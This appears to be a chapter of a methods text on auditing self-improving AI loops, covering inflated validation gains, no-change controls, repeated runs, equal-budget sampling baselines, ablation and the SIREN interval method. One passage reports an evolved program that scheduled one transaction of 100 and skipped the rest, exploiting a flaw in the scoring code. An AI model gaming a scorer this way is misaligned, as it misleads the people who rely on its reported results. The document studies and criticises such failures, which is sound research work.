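The accepted gains in a loop's log do not add up to its progress. If the loop measures both versions afresh at every step, each acceptance tends to add another upward error, as in the run of 100 useless changes whose gains totalled 56 standard deviations. If it keeps the incumbent's old score and reuses the same items, the scores in between cancel, and the total is just

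final measured score − starting measured score.

The winner's curse biases the final score upwards.

Hu and Tang compared reported and true gains in 151 loops with 16 selection items and 151 with 64. After 19 generations, the loops with 16 items reported an average gain of 17.0 points, but their true gain was 6.2. With 64 items, the average reported gain was lower (15.7 points) but the true gain was higher (9.6), so choosing between the two groups by reported gain would have favored the worse one.

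An audit of the whole loop replaces this total with new measurements:

1. Score the starting and final versions on items that no decision in the loop has used.
2. Put an unchanged system through the same measurements.
3. Repeat the whole loop with new seeds.
4. Spend the same budget on a simple method, such as repeated attempts at each task.
5. Test the final version on tasks that the loop did not work on.
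6. Remove the accepted changes one at a time.

### What a 64-item audit can detect

Hu and Tang tried the first step with small audit sets. Scoring two versions on 64 items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

| Estimate of the gain, loops with 16 selection items | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
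| The loop's own report | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| The report, with each winner's lead shrunk | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 0 | 10.7 points |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 0 | 5.7 points |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

The 64-item audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error by almost two thirds. Shrinking the winners' leads also removed most of the average bias, but it left errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings with greedy acceptance.

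An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2. The audit errors in the table fit a variance of about 0.17 per item, after allowing for noise in the 300 items used as ground truth. Earlier examples used 0.1. The variance is probably higher here because the first and last versions of a system disagree more often than two successive ones. At that variance, detecting a true gain of 5 points with 80% power takes about 420 items, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 2,600. A 64-item audit is therefore too small to confirm a small improvement, though it can expose a badly inflated report.

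### Reported and real gains of GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also audited the prompt optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2. Both choose a program by its score on a validation set that they reuse throughout the search. A 27-billion-parameter model proposed instructions for a 4-billion-parameter one, with five seeds per setting. The table compares the gain in validation score with the gain on 600 held-out items. The GEPA rows are for 1,000 evaluations.

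| Optimiser and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 items, GEPA's reported gain was 19.6 points too high. The final program's score was 14.1 points too high, and the starting program happened to score about 5.5 points too low on the same items. An audit therefore has to re-measure the starting program as well as the final one.

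GEPA overstated its gains more when it searched longer. In new runs of 2,250 evaluations with 16 items, it reported a gain of 45.0 points on TREC, but the real gain was 18.5. The gap was also wide when GEPA started from one of its own best programs, which left less to improve. It then reported gains of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

These results show that the validation score can't replace a score on a separate test set, at least on short tasks where the optimiser edits only instructions. They don't contradict GEPA's published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets.

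### Put an unchanged model through the same audit

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers for three rounds. They also ran an untrained copy through every evaluation, so any change in that copy's scores had to be measurement error.

Many studies of self-training now count the problems that a model learns or loses. When Xu and colleagues judged each of 200 mathematics problems by one answer, an untrained copy of the model appeared to learn six and lose nine. The model always chose its most likely next word, but some answers still changed because of how the server grouped requests. In a separate test, sending questions one at a time instead of 64 at once reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to four.

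Another common statistic starts with the problems that a model failed in all of 128 attempts and counts how many it solves at least once after training. The untrained copy "gained" seven of 25 such problems, each with a single success. Requiring two successes would exclude those seven but not all false gains. With that requirement, comparing all pairs of the experiments' eleven evaluations of the untrained model still gave a false rate of 5.8%, higher than the 4.8% that one self-trained model had scored. Estimates from only four of the eleven evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, so a control also needs several repeats.

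Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with an exact test. They pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether the trained model's success rate on each problem was higher, while limiting the false discovery rate. When they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as the trained model, the test found no improvements. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11 per seed, and self-training improved 0 to 2.

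The case for a measured control is very strong, because an untrained model can't have learned anything. The evidence about the limits of self-training is weaker, because it comes from three short rounds with one model family, and the test could easily miss a success rate below about 2%. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the stronger model's answers helped with five and self-training helped with two, but this difference could be due to chance.

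On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, one form of self-training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but turned 106 problems from solved to unsolved. A no-change control with the same number of evaluations turned a median of only eight from solved to unsolved, which helped to show that the training had done real damage.

### Repeat the whole loop

Scoring a loop's final version on many items measures that version precisely, but another run of the loop could produce a version with a different true gain. Hu and Tang ran a greedy loop eight times on TREC with the smaller model and 16 selection items. The true gain averaged 13.7 points with a standard error of 2.9, so the gains of individual runs had a standard deviation of about 8 points.

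*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated two methods in which a web-browsing agent writes notes after each task and consults them later. Each method was run three times on three benchmarks, as was an agent without notes. Results varied more between runs with notes in 17 of 24 comparisons. However, three runs give only a very rough estimate of variation, and both methods were compared with the same runs without notes. For one method, ReasoningBank, variation was larger in 10 of 12 groups of tasks, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the groups were independent.

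The agents' notes suggest how such differences grow. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated the distance with a formula for points on a sphere. This sometimes gave the right answer, so the agent saved the method. When the method entered the notes earlier, the agent used it more often in later tasks.

On the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank, which gives an agent notes from earlier tasks, raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, but this gain could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). The usual task order puts many easy tasks first, and in two shuffled orders the agent with notes averaged 4.5 points below the agent without them. Giving the note-writer more information about the tasks and the browser closed 31% of this gap. Ye and colleagues give good evidence that task order can turn an apparent gain into a loss. However, two shuffles are too few to show how large the loss usually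 is, and the main experiments tested only two published methods with one model.

A loop's developers may also run it many times and report only the best result. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how this affects comparisons between search methods. They ran three methods that evolve programs on five tasks, with 40 seeds and 200 iterations per seed. From these runs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of seeds, *k*. If the 40 scores are in increasing order, the chance that score number *i* is the best of *k* chosen at random is

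C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1)/C(40, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Multiplying each score by its chance and adding the products gives the expected best.

On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, the method EvoX came last with one seed and first with 40. The one-seed figure is an average over 40 runs, but the 40-seed figure is the best score observed. The 40-seed ranking therefore depends on three programs, one from each method, and another 40 seeds could change it. The study clearly shows that the number of seeds affects which method appears to win, but it is much weaker evidence about which method is best with 40.

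More seeds also made the search more likely to find a flaw in the scoring. On a task about scheduling 100 transactions, the method AdaEvolve produced a score over four times as high as any earlier result. The winning program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, which the scoring code did not detect. Two of the 40 runs produced such a program. Picking the best of ten runs would therefore select one 44% of the time, compared with 5% for a single run.

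### Give simple sampling the same budget

A loop may solve more tasks only because it makes more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four methods five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Parallel sampling made each attempt independently, and sequential refinement showed the agent its previous attempt. Harness evolution rewrote one harness shared across tasks between attempts, while harness scaling rewrote a separate harness for each task.

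The table gives averages over three models. In the first results column, the agent had no tests to check its work. In the second, it had the benchmark's own tests, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

| Method | Solved without tests | Solved with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
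| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

With tests, harness evolution seems to have raised the score by 11.4 points. But its average success rate on a single attempt was only 69.7%, so most of the increase came from having five attempts, and simple sampling did better with the same number.

This comparison slightly undervalues a loop that produces something reusable. Parallel sampling has to be repeated for every new task, while a better harness would keep helping with no extra compute. That benefit depends on the harness transferring to new tasks, so Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after.

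This result is evidence against large transferable gains, but it does not rule out smaller, useful ones. If the difference between the two harnesses has a variance of 0.1 per task, the standard error for one model is 5.4 points. Even if the three models' errors were independent, the average gain would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points.

The same study found a clear benefit on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to discover the rules by playing. Harness scaling raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of actions. The score rose on 19 games and fell on four (one-sided sign test, *p* = 0.001). The agent adapted its harness to each game, so the result shows learning within a game but does not test transfer to new ones.

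### Remove the accepted changes one at a time

A real total gain can still include useless changes. To find them, the auditor removes one accepted change at a time from the final version, compares the result with the complete version on the same items or seeds, and then restores the change. For the warmup kept in Karpathy's first session, this would be a fairer test than trying it again on different code.

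Testing the removal of one accepted change takes as many measurements as any other comparison, so checking all 15 accepted changes in a log takes 15 full-sized tests. A result close to zero is a reason to drop a change only if the test could have detected a loss large enough to matter.

The individual effects may not add up to the total. Suppose that two changes both make a model use the required answer format, and either one alone is enough to raise the score by 6 points. Removing just one doesn't lower the score, but removing both lowers it by 6 points. The auditor should therefore also remove suspected duplicates together. Some later edits will depend on earlier ones, and those also have to be removed as a group.

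Choosing which changes to drop is another round of selection, so the shortened version needs a final test on new items.

### SIREN's intervals for a shortlist

If a search ends with one version, an ordinary paired interval on untouched items is enough. If it ends with several finalists, and the same evaluation data must both choose between them and measure the result, the interval has to account for that choice. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method for this called SIREN:

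1. Freeze the shortlist, and collect evaluation items that the search never used.
2. Split the items in half at random.
3. Score every finalist on the first half, and give each a weight proportional to exp(score/τ). A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the leader.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the finalists' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat with other splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
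6. Estimate how much each item affects the answer, both through the weights and through the final scores. Randomly reweight the items many times to get an interval.

The guarantee requires many independent items, a fixed shortlist and weights that vary smoothly with the scores. Always choosing the highest-scoring finalist breaks the last condition when finalists are nearly tied. In a simulation of such cases, intervals based on that rule contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for SIREN's smooth weights. The interval also leaves out how much the shortlist would change if the search ran again.

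The weights depend heavily on τ. In the main experiments, τ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, so finalists scoring 30% and 40% would get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. SIREN therefore estimated something close to the shortlist's average score, although most developers would deploy the highest-scoring finalist.

The paper's main comparison measured both methods against the value for SIREN's own weighting. On mathematics questions, after a random search over instructions, the winner's score was on average 3.1 points above this value, while SIREN's estimate was almost exactly equal to it. When Zhang and colleagues instead compared each method with the fresh-data value it was meant to estimate, the average errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. The theory and simulations support SIREN's intervals under their assumptions, but the experiments with real models do not show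 that its point estimates are more accurate than the winner's score on a separate evaluation set.

### What a report needs to include

Hu and Tang cite a 2026 audit by Arce, which found that 41 papers on self-improving agents commonly omitted controls needed for valid conclusions. According to the audit's title, most of the papers failed on at least two counts. This is evidence of weak reporting across the field, but a gain can be real even if a control is missing. Researchers would have to rerun the loops to find out how many of the gains are real.

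A reader can check much more of a result if the report includes the following:

| What to report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Results of the starting and final versions on every untouched item | The gain, its standard error, and which abilities the system lost |
| Results of every complete run, with its seed and task order | Whether the loop usually works, and whether someone picked the best run |
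| Several no-change controls with as many measurements as the real loop | How much apparent progress the evaluation produces by itself |
| The numbers of proposals, evaluations and attempts, and the total computing cost | Whether simple sampling does as well for the same budget |
| The acceptance rule and a log of all candidates, including rejected and failed ones | How many chances luck had |
| Results on new tasks, with the number of tasks | Whether the gain transfers, and how large a gain the test could have missed |
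| The final code or instructions, the scoring program and the removal tests | Which changes matter, and whether any of them exploit the scoring |
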